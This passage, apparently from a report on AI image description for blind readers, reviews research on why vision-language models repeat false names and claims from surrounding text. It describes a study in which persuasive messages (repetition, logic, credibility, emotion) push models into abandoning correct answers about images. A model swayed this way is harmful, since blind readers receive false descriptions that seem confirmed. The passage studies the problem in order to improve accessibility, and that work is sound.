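To find out what controlled the choice, Hua and colleagues changed individual attention heads, components that move information between parts of the input. Multiplying the output of one head in Qwen2.5-VL by ten raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures from 34.5% to 47.5% but lowered accuracy on Pascal VOC captions from 86.0% to 55.0%. Strengthening a different head raised caption accuracy and lowered picture accuracy.

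A third head, which the team calls a router head, promoted whichever source the question was about. Strengthening it raised accuracy on Pascal VOC captions from 86.0% to 92.3% and on CIFAR-10 pictures by about ten points, but lowered caption accuracy for the birds by five. These interventions are stronger evidence than the probes because they changed the model's answers. They also suggest a difficulty for alt text. A question such as "What does the caption say?" specifies one source, but a request to describe an image in context makes both relevant, so the model has to decide how to use each.

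### An equation for the choice

Models follow the text in some of these experiments and the picture in others. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) propose one rule that can produce both outcomes. They borrowed it from research on human perception, where a similar rule describes how people combine conflicting information from different senses. When researchers blur what people see, for example, people rely more on touch.

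Let a_T be the answer that the text supports and a_V the answer that the image supports. The model's preference between them is the logarithm of their odds:

s_J = log [ P(a_T | text, image) / P(a_V | text, image) ]

A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely. A positive score favors the text's answer, a negative score favors the image's, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

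Bayes' rule says that the odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence, meaning how much more probable it would be under one answer than under the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Barua and colleagues also assume that the model treats the text and the image as independent once the answer is fixed. The evidence from both sources can then be added:

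s_J = e_T + e_V + prior

The prior is the model's preference when it has only the question. The text evidence e_T is log [ P(text | a_T) / P(text | a_V) ], and the image evidence e_V is the same expression with the image in place of the text. The researchers can't read either value directly from the model, but they can easily calculate both. They give the model the question with only the text, record its preference, and subtract the prior to get e_T. They do the same with only the image to get e_V, which is usually negative because the image favors a_V.

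This version assumes that each source has the same effect in combination as it has alone. Real models may give one source too much or too little influence, so the final equation adds a weight for each:

s_J = b_T e_T + b_V e_V + prior

The weights b_T and b_V are fixed for a given model and dataset, while the evidence changes from example to example. A model can therefore follow the text either because it gives text a high weight or because the text in that example is very clear.

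### How well the equation predicts

Barua and colleagues tested the equation on 2,765 questions with conflicting text and images, using four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They took 2,000 of the questions and their false texts from Deng's team and made the other 765 from photographs of real-world scenes. For each question, they used six levels of blur for the image and six versions of the text, with between none and all of its words replaced by random ones. This gave 36 combinations per question.

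The team fitted the two weights on the 11 combinations in which at most one source was damaged. They then predicted the model's preferences on new questions in the 25 combinations with damage to both. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the scores that a rule accounts for.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.609 | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0.592 |
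| Add the evidence without weights | 0.717 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Add the evidence with weights | 0.852 | 0.800 | 0.692 | 0.860 |

The weighted equation fit best in every column, so the models evidently combined the text and the image rather than using only the source with higher confidence. Adding a term that let the effect of the text depend on the image improved R² by no more than 0.001, which supports the assumption that the model adds the two kinds of evidence separately. The equation fits Gemma3-4B noticeably less well.

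The weights also worked for other ways of degrading the images and texts. The team blacked out parts of the images and had another model make the texts progressively vaguer. In one example, a brand of skis went from "clearly visible" to "faintly visible" and eventually to a rumor about some European manufacturer. Weights from the earlier experiment predicted the new results almost as well as weights fitted to those results, with R² at most 0.021 lower.

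On undamaged inputs, for every model and dataset, the average text evidence was between 1.4 and 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence. Barua and colleagues expected this, because a text that states the answer needs less interpretation than a picture. Two of the models, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, weighted the text only 56% to 68% as heavily as the image. The other two weighted the sources roughly equally or favored the text. Much of what Deng's team called blind faith could therefore come from the clarity of the text, with the model's bias strengthening or weakening the effect.

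### "Fleeing" or "standing"

Suppose someone reposts the Eastmere photograph with the words "A woman fleeing the dam failure", and a model has to choose between "fleeing" and "standing". Let the text evidence be 4 and the image evidence −3. The model gives text a weight of 0.8 and images a weight of 1.0, and has no prior preference. All of these numbers are invented. The score is:

s_J = 0.8 × 4 + 1.0 × (−3) + 0 = 0.2

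The text's word, "fleeing", scores slightly higher than "standing" even though the image has more weight, because the post is more explicit than the photograph. The score converts to a probability of 55% for "fleeing" and 45% for "standing". A system that always picks the more likely word would still write "fleeing" every time.

| Change to the example | e_T | e_V | Score | Probability of the text's answer |
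|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −3 | 0.2 | 55% |
| The photograph is blurred | 4 | −1 | 2.2 | 90% |
| The post is vaguer | 3 | −3 | −0.6 | 35% |
| The choice is between two names | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 96% |

The averages that Barua and colleagues report for Qwen3.5-4B on everyday photographs resemble the first row. The text evidence was 6.13 and the image evidence −3.01, with weights of 0.426 and 0.756 and a prior of −0.15. The equation then gives about 0.18, which slightly favors the text even though the image had nearly twice the weight. For the real-world scenes, the weights were similar but the image evidence was only −1.65, and the result was about 1.0.

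Names are a more serious problem. A photograph of an unfamiliar woman with no badge or caption in the frame offers almost no evidence for "Anna Reyes" over another woman's name, so e_V is close to zero and the model's choice depends almost entirely on the text. Giving the image more weight would not help, because the weight multiplies a value near zero. The image could count against a man's name, but not against another woman's.

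The 96% applies only if a model writes a name. In that case, the calculation shows that the picture has almost no influence on which name it writes. The 96% is not the chance that a model will name her, because a model describing Eastmere could also write "a woman", which fits both names. The equation leaves out that option, since Barua and colleagues always compared two incompatible answers, such as two colors or two brands.

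The scores also predict answers less reliably when a model only slightly prefers one source over the other. To check the scores, the team let the models reason before choosing between the two answers, and discarded cases in which the choice depended on the order of the options. The models chose the answer that the score favored in 75% to 82% of the remaining cases. Agreement was 82% to 94% for the third of cases with the strongest preferences, but only 63% to 69% for the weakest third. A difference as small as 0.2 could easily reverse once a model reasons.

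### When the text contains no false claim

A model can also choose a wrong word that the text never mentions. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* by having VLMs fill in a blank in a caption. In one picture, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. The caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and a model may write "volleyball", the word a reader would expect without seeing the picture.

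The team tested five models on 2,839 captions. They had each model fill the blank without the picture, and measured how strongly it preferred its own guess to the correct word:

linguistic prior = P(guess) / (P(guess) + P(correct word))

If a model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" 0.05, dividing 0.60 by their sum, 0.65, gives 0.92. Annotators also counted how many of the visible details relevant to the answer appeared in the caption. For a picture of a woman holding a baby near a signed surface, they listed five relevant details, and the caption mentioned four of them, for a coverage of 0.8.

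Correct answers were less likely in all five models when the linguistic prior was strong, and more likely in four of them when coverage was higher. The coverage result fits earlier studies in which context helped, since text that mentions what is in the picture seems to help a model find the right details. But the result is a correlation, so it could also mean that fuller captions tend to accompany easier pictures.

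Fang and colleagues asked the models yes-or-no questions about the same pictures to find out where the wrong words came from. For the beach picture, they asked whether anyone was playing soccer, whether the women were playing soccer and the men volleyball, and whether it was the other way round. They compared two groups of captions for which the model had guessed wrong from the text alone. When it was also given the picture, the model kept its wrong guess in the "biased" group and switched to the correct word in the "no-bias" group.

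| Model | Correct object present (biased / no-bias) | Correct pairing accepted (biased / no-bias) | False pairing rejected (biased / no-bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9% / 98.7% | 87.5% / 94.4% | 16.1% / 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1% / 78.2% | 74.4% / 89.4% | 25.6% / 57.6% |
| OneVision 1.5 4B | 86.4% / 93.9% | 88.6% / 95.8% | 25.0% / 52.7% |
| OneVision 1.5 8B | 83.8% / 95.4% | 83.8% / 97.5% | 29.7% / 61.1% |

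Even in the biased group, the models usually recognised the correct object and accepted the correct pairing. The groups differed most in rejecting the false pairing, by 33.7 points on average. A model could accept both that the women were playing soccer and that they were playing volleyball.

Part of this pattern may come from a tendency to say yes. The correct answer was "yes" to questions about what was present and "no" to questions about false pairings, so a model that always said yes would get every question of the first kind right and every question of the second kind wrong. This tendency would explain why false pairings were hard to reject in both groups. It would explain less well why they were so much harder to reject in the biased group, unless models say yes more readily to statements they would already predict.

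Some models answered all of these questions correctly and still wrote the wrong word, but this was uncommon. When the linguistic prior was 0.99 or higher, models that had answered every question correctly completed 90% to 96% of the captions correctly. Below 0.99, they completed 93% to 98%. The largest drop, 7.8 points, came from groups of only 99 and 43 captions. A strong linguistic prior may therefore override what a model has correctly identified, but it seems more common for the model to fail to rule out the expected word.

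The team also reworded captions to weaken the expectation while keeping their meaning. For "A man holding a __ at the dinner table", a Qwen2.5 model wrote "corn". When the caption began with "At the dinner table" instead, the model correctly wrote "baby". The team assembled 500 such pairs to show that the effect can occur, so they don't indicate how often it does. Rewording can also affect a model in other ways. Fang and colleagues add that larger models often overcome this type of conflict, and that testing them will require pictures with less obvious evidence.

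In the Eastmere case, a post about a dam failure could lead a model to write that the woman is "wading to safety", although the post never says so. This would not strictly be a text echo, but it would still be false, and the model might not have written it without the post. A blind reader would have no more reason to doubt it than a text echo.

### From a short answer to a whole description

None of these experiments required a model to decide what to mention. Deng's and Hua's teams used question answering, Barua's compared the probabilities of two fixed answers to a question, and Fang's had models complete a sentence that someone else had written. The mechanism should still apply to free description, since a VLM also chooses the words of a description by combining the text, the image and its own expectations. But the percentages don't carry over, so a text preference ratio of 85% doesn't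 mean that 85% of a model's descriptions, or of the statements in them, would repeat a false post.

Models could make fewer errors in free description than in these tests, because they can leave out the disputed detail. A model asked what the woman in the red coat is doing has to name an action, but one asked to describe the photograph can mention the coat, the car and the water without mentioning fleeing.

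A request for alt text could produce more errors than a question about the image, because a question directs the model to the detail that matters. The models in the study by Fang and colleagues often recognised the soccer game when asked about it but still filled the blank with something else. A request for alt text may also encourage the model to use the post.

The words a model has already written can also affect its next choice. Suppose it begins the Eastmere description with "Mayor Anna Reyes is". Readers expect a mayor in a disaster to be doing something, and training on news stories probably makes the model more likely to write an action verb next. In the invented example, if the name raised the prior in favor of the post's verb from 0 to 1, the score would rise from 0.2 to 1.2 and the probability of that verb from 55% to 77%. Barua and colleagues did not measure this effect, and its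 real size may be quite different. But it would mean that a name the photograph cannot disprove could lead the model to add an action that the photograph contradicts.

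## How names, claims and interpretations pass from text to description

Some kinds of borrowed text are much easier to check against an image than others. In *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, Mohanbabu and Pavel imagine a vacation listing that falsely mentions a basketball hoop and calls the house "jaw-dropping". A photograph of the whole yard would disprove the claim about the hoop, but it couldn't settle whether the house is "jaw-dropping", because that is the owner's interpretation. A photograph also rarely shows a stranger's name, so if the listing gave the owner's name, a picture of a man on the porch wouldn't show whether the name was his.

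### Writing the caption first and the names afterwards

Newspaper captions are full of names. Biten, Gomez and colleagues (2019) collected 466,000 captioned images from the New York Times for *Good News, Everyone! Context driven entity-aware captioning for news images*. They found that 95% of the caption sentences contained at least one named entity, a term they use for people, places, organisations, dates and percentages.

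These captions serve a different purpose from alt text. A sighted reader sees the caption next to the picture and expects it to add facts that the picture doesn't show. A model trained on such captions learns to add facts of this kind too. If a site used the model's output as alt text, a blind reader would think the picture showed them.

News articles constantly introduce new names, and older captioning models could write only words they had learned in training. Biten and colleagues solved this problem in two stages. They first replaced the names and dates in the training captions with labels, so that "Albert Einstein taught in Princeton University in 1921" became "PERSON taught in ORGANIZATION in DATE". Their model learned to write captions in this form from an image and its article. For each word it wrote, the model also gave every sentence in the article a weight that determined how much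 that sentence influenced the caption.

In the second stage, the system replaces each label with a name of the same type, using the weights to choose a sentence from the article. If that sentence mentions several people, the system takes their names in the order they appear.

Suppose an article about the Eastmere flood says, "Mayor Anna Reyes visited Lena Ortiz, who waited two hours beside her car." The photograph shows Ortiz, and the model writes "PERSON stands beside a car". The model may well give the article's sentence the highest weight, since it mentions a car. The system then replaces PERSON with the first name in that sentence and produces "Anna Reyes stands beside a car". It has picked the right sentence but given Ortiz the mayor's name. The image can influence which sentence the system picks, because the model uses it when calculating the weights, but it doesn't affect which of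 the two names the system inserts.

Some of the errors the team published are easier to notice. For a picture of a Ms Ford and her husband, the system wrote "Ford and Ford in their home in Echo Park". A version that used the article only to fill in the labels described the hockey player Sidney Crosby with "Crosby of Vancouver won the Crosby in several seasons". A reader who can't see the picture would still suspect an error in these descriptions, but would have no reason to suspect one in "Anna Reyes stands beside a car".

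### What a correct name means in these tests

Biten and colleagues measured how well their system inserted names by comparing its captions with the journalists' captions. For their best system, 9.19% of the named entities in the generated captions also appeared in the journalists' captions (precision), and the system included 8.21% of the journalists' named entities (recall). When they also counted partial matches, such as "Falletta" for "JoAnn Falletta", the figures rose to about 21% and 19%.

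Neither measure checks who is in the picture. If a journalist wrote "Lena Ortiz, left, speaks to Anna Reyes" and a system wrote "Anna Reyes, left, speaks to Lena Ortiz", both scores would be 100% even though the system had swapped the women's names. A mismatch doesn't prove an error either, because the journalist may have mentioned the town while the system mentioned the date.

A cautious description can also score badly. *A Benchmarking Methodology to Assess Open-Source Video Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar measures for news videos. In one, Gemma 3 correctly identified a man as Malcolm Metcalf, 89, and scored 100% for both precision and recall. LLaVA-NeXT-Video described "two pilots in the cockpit" and scored zero for both because it omitted the name, which was available in the on-screen text or voiceover. A name printed on the screen is visual evidence, so Gemma 3 could have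 been right to use it. But the scoring would also favor a model that took the name from a web page and guessed which pilot it belonged to.

### Later systems and their scores

Later researchers tried to connect names to images more closely. In *Visual News*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue that removing names from the first stage also removes useful clues, such as what kind of event a person is likely to attend. Their system can copy words from the first 300 tokens of the article or from a list of its named entities. It uses the image to adjust how it represents the article's words, whereas earlier systems encoded the article and image separately.

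*Visual News* also reports an average of 0.84 people's names per caption in USA Today, compared with 0.46 at the BBC. Models trained on one outlet's captions generally did worse on another's. Whether a description names someone may therefore depend partly on the captioning habits of the outlet that supplied the training data.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe several other approaches in *EAMA*. ICECAP (2020) still wrote a caption with labels, but instead of taking names in order, it learned to predict which word in the relevant sentences should replace each label. Qu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to match faces with names. This comes closest to checking whether a name belongs to a particular person, but it requires a visible face and doesn't help with places or organisations.

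EAMA trains a VLM on two extra tasks. The first is to classify whether a sentence from the article matches the image. The correct answer is "yes" if the sentence contains a visible named entity from the journalist's caption. The second is to pick out the named entities in the article that the journalist used in the caption. The trained model then selects sentences and names from the article to help it write the caption.

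A model trained on the first task learns which names tend to go with an image, but not necessarily which person has which name. If the journalist's caption mentioned only Ortiz, the sentence about Reyes visiting Ortiz would still count as a match. The second task deliberately includes entities that the image does not show, which makes sense for newspaper captions but would encourage text echo in alt text.

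These are the scores for exact matches on Biten and colleagues' test images. All but the first row come from *EAMA*.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biten and colleagues' best system (2019) | 9.19% | 8.21% |
| Tran and colleagues, caption written in one step (2020) | 22.20% | 18.70% |
| Qu and colleagues, with face-name matching (2024) | 24.30% | 25.54% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 without training on news captions | 17.19% | 10.96% |
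| LLaVA-v1.5 with training on news captions | 25.69% | 24.41% |
| EAMA (2024) | 27.58% | 28.92% |

The scores roughly tripled in five years, but more than 70% of EAMA's named entities still did not match the journalist's. News training also made LLaVA-v1.5 better at producing the expected names. Without it, the model included an average of 1.22 named entities per caption, while journalists included 3.43. Using fewer names lowers the recall of a model without news training, but it may be an advantage in alt text.

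Giving a model more of the article did not help it choose names. On another set of New York Times images, Zhang and colleagues compared a model given the text around each image with one given the full article. With the full article, precision fell from 29.22% to 27.71% and recall from 31.32% to 30.03%. The differences are small, but a full article contains more names, most of which probably have nothing to do with the picture.

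More recent models make the two-stage method unnecessary, since a developer can ask them for names directly. *MUNIChus* (Chen, Plum and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on BBC images in nine languages. The prompt instructed models to "identify and include: people's names, locations, and organisations" and to connect what the image showed to the news, but it did not include instructions for when they couldn't identify who was in the picture.

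The team did not report precision and recall for names, partly because software for finding names works poorly in languages such as Sinhala and Urdu. They instead used BLEU-4 and CIDEr, the measures of shared wording that Srivatsan and colleagues used for tweets. The best average CIDEr score was 56.34, for a model trained on the BBC captions, while an image-only captioning model with automatic translation scored 4.03. The article evidently helps a model write what a journalist would write, but the scores don't measure how often it names the right person.

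### Why a describer may depend on text for names

A system that recognised Anna Reyes's face could tell that the woman by the car was someone else. But in 2024, Mohanbabu and Pavel reported that OpenAI and Google's Gemini explicitly prohibited identifying people in images, for reasons such as privacy. GPT-4V would reply that it could not identify the people in a picture. The companies may have changed these rules since then.

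A model under such a rule has to get people's names from text in the picture, such as a name badge or the back of a football shirt, or, if there is none, from the surrounding page. The rule also prevents the model from using a face to reject a wrong name, so the image evidence in Barua and colleagues' equation would stay near zero even for a celebrity whose face the model could otherwise recognise.

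The rule affects people more than objects or places. One context-aware description in Mohanbabu and Pavel's study mentioned Grammy trophies where the context-free one mentioned gramophone trophies. The shape of the trophies supports the more specific name. Another identified the Annapurna Range in the Himalayas, which someone could check against other photographs of the peaks. A model can take such names from the page and then look for visible features that support them.

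Mohanbabu and Pavel argue that a system can give blind readers people's names without a privacy risk by using only names that the page has already published. This is a good argument when the page makes clear who is in the picture. If a caption says that a photograph shows the computer scientist Grace Hopper, sighted readers can see her name, and there is little reason to withhold it from blind readers.

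The fact that a name is already on the page is a weaker reason to include it in an image description when the page doesn't connect the name to the picture. Suppose an article names a man the police have arrested and illustrates the story with an old photograph of a shopper outside the same store. A description that gives the shopper the suspect's name adds an accusation that was not in the article, even though the name was already public.

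### Persuading a model to accept a false claim

An image often contains enough evidence to check a claim about what people are doing or how many of them there are, but a model may still accept a false claim. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), a different team from EAMA's, studied whether persuasive messages could make VLMs abandon correct answers.

ConText-VQA, short for "conflicting text" and visual question answering, contains 920 multiple-choice questions about images, selected from 2,000 because all 11 models tested answered them correctly. Each question comes with four messages, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, that argue for the wrong option to which the models had given the highest average confidence.

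One picture shows several birds, and the question asks about the position of the highest one. The correct answer is that it is in flight, but the messages argue that it is sitting:

- The repetition message insists that the answer is sitting "no matter how you look at it".
- The logical message claims that the bird's wings are folded and that the lack of motion blur shows it is still.
- The credibility message makes a similar argument in the voice of an experienced data scientist.
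- The emotional message describes the bird as resting comfortably and evoking calm.

Every message also says outright that the false answer is correct and the true one is wrong. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of questions they still answered correctly after one message.

| Model | Repetition | Logic | Credibility | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
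| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 59.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| Average of all 11 models | 50.9% | 43.5% | 51.3% | 61.5% |

Accuracy fell from 100% by more than 48.2 percentage points on average. Logical messages lowered accuracy the most overall, but they had little effect on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers changed much more often in response to simple insistence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extensive training to follow instructions may explain this. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the messages, which may have affected its results.

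The first message had the largest effect. Up to three more lowered GPT-4o's average accuracy only from 69.9% to 66.5%. InternVL3-8B's initial confidence was below 25% for nearly all the false answers it eventually accepted. By the end, 28.7% of those answers were in the highest confidence band. A description system that removed only the statements its model was unsure about would therefore miss some false claims.

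### A user who argues and a page that asserts

Unlike most web pages, the messages in ConText-VQA pressure the model directly by naming the correct answer and instructing the model to reject it. The Eastmere post is written for people on social media and contains no instructions for how a model should describe the photograph. A model that has learned to cooperate with users may give in to an insistent user more readily than to a page it is reading.

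The messages can also supply false visual evidence. The logical message says that the bird is sitting and also describes folded wings. A post saying that the mayor is helping residents flee makes a claim about an event but contains no invented visual details, such as an outstretched hand. Some captions describe a picture this closely, and a false one might mislead a model much as the logical messages did.

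The multiple-choice format matters too, because alt text could leave out the bird's position. The researchers also chose the most tempting wrong option for each question, so the average doesn't measure the effect of an arbitrary false sentence.

Two of the models were also tested in Deng and colleagues' experiment, which is closer to reading a web page because the false text came with the question. In that experiment, GPT-4o lost about eight points of accuracy on everyday photographs, compared with 74 after the repetition messages, and GPT-4o mini lost about 18, compared with 83. The experiments used different questions, and Deng's team warned the models that the text might be wrong, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of arguing. Still, it suggests that the 48.2-point average would be a poor estimate of how often models follow false text on web pages.

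In ConText-VQA, every model could answer the question correctly before it was given the false claim. An alt text system that uses context may read the post before it writes anything, which is a weakness because it has no earlier answer to keep to.

Models can also add claims from an article without being pressured or given false text. Chen and colleagues publish a GPT-4o caption that reads "Residents at Oak Court enjoy a flower-arranging class in Blaby". The BBC's caption says that Patricia Tomlinson and her friends are arranging flowers there. A photograph can show people arranging flowers, but it would be hard to see that they live at Oak Court or are attending a class. Another GPT-4o caption says that two people are tackling a hill for a hospice fundraiser, though a picture probably wouldn't show why they were climbing it.

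These claims may well be true, and a newspaper reader would have no reason to object to them. They show that one short sentence can combine a visible action with a purpose or social role taken from the article. To someone who checked only the action, the whole sentence would seem well supported.

### Trophies that "symbolize" a brand

One image in Mohanbabu and Pavel's study shows the singer Billie Eilish holding several Grammy trophies. It accompanied a post on X (formerly Twitter) about her "brand transformation" and her rise as a global phenomenon. In the context-aware description, the gleam of the trophies "symbolizes both a brand transformation and her rise as a global phenomenon".

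The trophies and their golden color were visible, but the meaning came from the post. Mohanbabu and Pavel's system was supposed to remove phrases that it could not match to something in the image. It could match the awards easily but didn't test what a later sentence said about them, which may be how the interpretation survived. The description also referred to Eilish's "aesthetic", another word from the post.

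The researchers counted such sentences as subjective, separately from factual errors, which is reasonable because nobody can count or measure what a trophy symbolizes. But a description could then contain no factual errors and still present the publicity in a post as the meaning of a photograph.

The context-free description also interpreted the image, saying that it conveyed "a sense of accomplishment and pride" in the person's achievements in music. A viewer might agree, or might see relief instead, and could support either reading by pointing to the person's smile and armful of trophies, but nothing in the picture suggests "brand transformation".

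The Eilish sentence shows that a page can supply a very specific interpretation that a model would be unlikely to invent from the image alone. It doesn't show that context makes descriptions more subjective in general, because Mohanbabu and Pavel saw fewer subjective statements overall in the context-aware descriptions.

A listener who hears "symbolizes" can at least tell that the sentence is interpreting the picture. Political framing may be harder to notice because it can come from a single noun. If an article calls the people in a photograph rioters, a describer could use the same word for a crowd that is only standing in a square. The Eilish example doesn't show how often this happens.

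### The walk that the Harry and Meghan description left out

Removing interpretation can also remove useful information. Another image in the study came from a news article about a "protective" gesture that Prince Harry made toward Meghan Markle. The context-free description described a man and a woman walking side by side with serious expressions. The context-aware description named them and gave many details of their clothes, hair and surroundings, but didn't mention their expressions or that they were walking together.

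The system did not repeat the word "protective", so it avoided that part of the article's interpretation. But it also left out visible details that could help a reader form an opinion about the couple. Two participants said they could imagine the picture better from the context-free description, and a third wanted the two descriptions combined.

Mohanbabu and Pavel treat the missing details as subjective. "Serious" is partly a judgment, but a photograph can show two people walking side by side. A describer could avoid calling the gesture protective by saying where Harry's hand is and which way he is facing. Neither short description did this, although the gesture was the subject of the article.

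The context-aware description also included an interpretation, ending with the claim that the couple's clothes and surroundings suggested a significant event. That claim at least included reasons, which the sentence about Eilish's brand could not.

### Checking the Eastmere echo

The echo "Mayor Anna Reyes helps residents flee the dam failure in Eastmere" combines names, claims and an interpretation. Each part needs different evidence.

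| Part of the echo | Kind of content | What could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| The woman is Anna Reyes | Name | The photographer's own caption for the woman in the red coat, or someone who knows Reyes and looks at the picture |
| Reyes is the mayor | Claim | The town's official website |
| The place is Eastmere | Name | A recognisable building, other photographs of the street, or location data saved with the image |
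| A dam has failed | Claim | A statement from the dam's operator or the emergency services |
| The woman is helping residents | Claim | The photograph, which shows nobody for her to help |
| The residents are fleeing | Interpretation of people leaving | An evacuation order, or the residents' own accounts |

The photograph is some evidence that the dam failed, because a dry street would have made the claim less likely. But heavy rain or a burst pipe could also have flooded the street, and a closer look at the water wouldn't reveal the cause.

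"Flee" is the hardest word to classify. It includes the claim that people left their homes, which a different photograph could support by showing families with suitcases on the road out of town. It also implies that they left quickly because they were in danger. A describer with only that photograph could mention the families, the suitcases and the direction they were walking, but would need to know why they left before choosing "flee" over "leave".

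## What blind readers conclude when description and page agree

Most people who hear the Eastmere echo have no town website, location data or photographer's caption to check it against. They can only compare the description with the post, and an echo fits because it repeats the post. They hear a claim from a person who may be mistaken or lying, then hear it again from a program that has supposedly looked at the photograph. The repetition sounds like confirmation, although the program may have copied the claim from the post.

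Repeating the post in the description also hides the disagreement between the post and the picture. A description of the picture itself, such as "A woman in a red coat stands beside a parked car in a flooded street", would leave a blind reader wondering where the residents mentioned in the post were. That question may be the reader's only sign that something is wrong with the post.

A puzzling description is useful only if readers treat it as a warning, and they often don't. The clearest evidence comes from *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, a pair of studies by MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017).

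### A tennis racquet in a tweet about Italy

The first study took place in person with six Twitter users. Four had been blind since birth, and two had minimal light perception. All used VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader. They first went through their own feeds, thinking aloud, and then opened an account that the researchers had filled with 14 tweets.

Microsoft software had described each tweet's picture without using the tweet's text. Six descriptions were mostly accurate, four were correct but left out something important, and four were completely wrong. The researchers told participants that an algorithm had written the descriptions and that some would be wrong. They also explained that openings such as "I'm not really sure but I think" reflected the algorithm's confidence.

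In one tweet, the New York Times asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The picture showed two copies of the statue of David, altered so that one had an arm around the other. After a disclaimer that it was not really confident, the software described a person holding a tennis racquet.

One participant concluded that the picture showed a tennis player and suggested that "maybe she's gay". Another couldn't connect the racquet to Italy, but he thought the linked article might explain it and became more curious about the story. Before the researchers told him what the picture showed, he allowed only for a small mistake, saying he would understand if the racquet turned out to be a badminton paddle or a beach ball.

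In a tweet, Hillary Clinton urged readers to prove wrong those who believed America's best days were over. The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the software described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. A 56-year-old participant thought the tweet would make more sense if the skateboarder were an older man. She had said she only half trusted the descriptions and asked her daughter about a photo before retweeting it. But she admitted she would probably have retweeted this one as a picture of a skateboarder, and imagined her friends asking why she was suddenly posting about politics.

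A fourth participant said of the descriptions, "When it made sense, I tended to trust it." This is a reasonable rule when the software doesn't use the tweet's text, because a bad mistake will often clash with that text. The rule fails when a description repeats the tweet, because the two will agree even if the description is wrong about the image.

Six people are too few to show how common these reactions are. Thinking aloud may also have encouraged them to explain pictures they would normally have skipped, and the software was much worse than current models. But the researchers had warned the participants more explicitly than most websites would.

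The participants also had a clue that something was wrong, because the description came from the image alone and mentioned a racquet, which sounded odd beside a question about Italy. A model that had read the tweet might have written that a gay couple was embracing in Italy. With no racquet to explain, a blind reader might never have learned that the picture showed two statues.

### Four ways to word a warning

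MacLeod's team then tested whether different wording could make people more suspicious. In an online experiment, 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users in the United States heard ten tweets in random order, each with its author, text and a computer-generated description. Four descriptions fit their tweets well, four clashed with them, and two were in between. The team warned everyone that the descriptions might be inaccurate.

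Each participant heard one of four kinds of confidence statement before the descriptions. These are the opening words for a picture that the software described with 80% confidence:

| | Stresses being right | Stresses being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In words | "I'm really confident" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong" |
| In numbers | "There's an 80% chance" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong" |

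After each tweet, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the description had improved their understanding of the image. They later answered questions about their trust in each description and in the descriptions as a whole.

Overall trust averaged 3.9 out of 5, with no significant difference between the four groups. People trusted the descriptions that fit their tweets only slightly more than the ones that clashed, at 2.0 versus 1.9 on a three-point scale. When they rated how much the descriptions helped them understand the image, the average was 3.9 for the ones that fit and 3.6 for the clashing ones. All four clashing descriptions were at least partly wrong, so these ratings support the first study's finding that people trusted the software too much. The survey did not measure how many people invented explanations for the clashes.

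The wording had its clearest effect on the descriptions that clashed.

| Average rating | Stresses being right | Stresses being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clashing descriptions: trust (out of 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Clashing descriptions: understanding of the image (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Fitting descriptions: understanding of the image (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Whether the warning used words or numbers made no significant difference. MacLeod and colleagues recommended stressing the chance of error in either form.

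However, the two verbal framings weren't always equally strong. When the software gave a description only a 5% chance of being right, one group heard "I'm only sort of confident" and the other heard "I have absolutely no idea". The second phrase is a much blunter warning, which may explain part of the effect.

Stressing that the descriptions could be wrong made participants rely less on those that clashed with the tweets and more on those that fit, which the team considered ideal. But some of the descriptions that fit were also wrong. In a tweet asking for wildlife photos, a picture of two otters was described as a bear swimming. In a grocery chain's tweet about summer entertaining, a picture of pasta with pesto and basil was described as broccoli. Both descriptions sounded natural beside the tweets, so participants had little reason to suspect them.

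When a description fit the page, its wording made no significant difference to trust. A general warning such as "I could be wrong" would therefore probably do little to make listeners doubt a description that repeats the surrounding text, because they would notice no mismatch between the two. The experiment did not test this directly, and a three-point scale could easily miss a small effect.

Confidence statements can also be badly wrong. ESPN tweeted that an alligator had interrupted a round of golf, with a picture of the alligator on the course. The software reported a 98% chance that the picture showed a horse on a green field. A model given the tweet's text would very likely have written "alligator", which is a good reason to provide the text.

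### Why participants preferred descriptions that used the page

Twelve blind and low-vision people compared the two kinds of description in *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, Mohanbabu and Pavel's study of their Chrome extension. Seven were totally blind, five had some light perception, and all twelve already used AI to describe images.

In the first task, participants spent two minutes on a web page and then received a context-free and a context-aware description of one of its images. They did this for six pages. The descriptions came in random order, and the researchers did not tell participants which was which. Participants preferred the context-aware description 76% of the time, and also gave it higher average ratings:

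| Rating from 1 to 5 | Context-free | Context-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.48 | 4.13 |
| Relevance | 3.79 | 4.09 |
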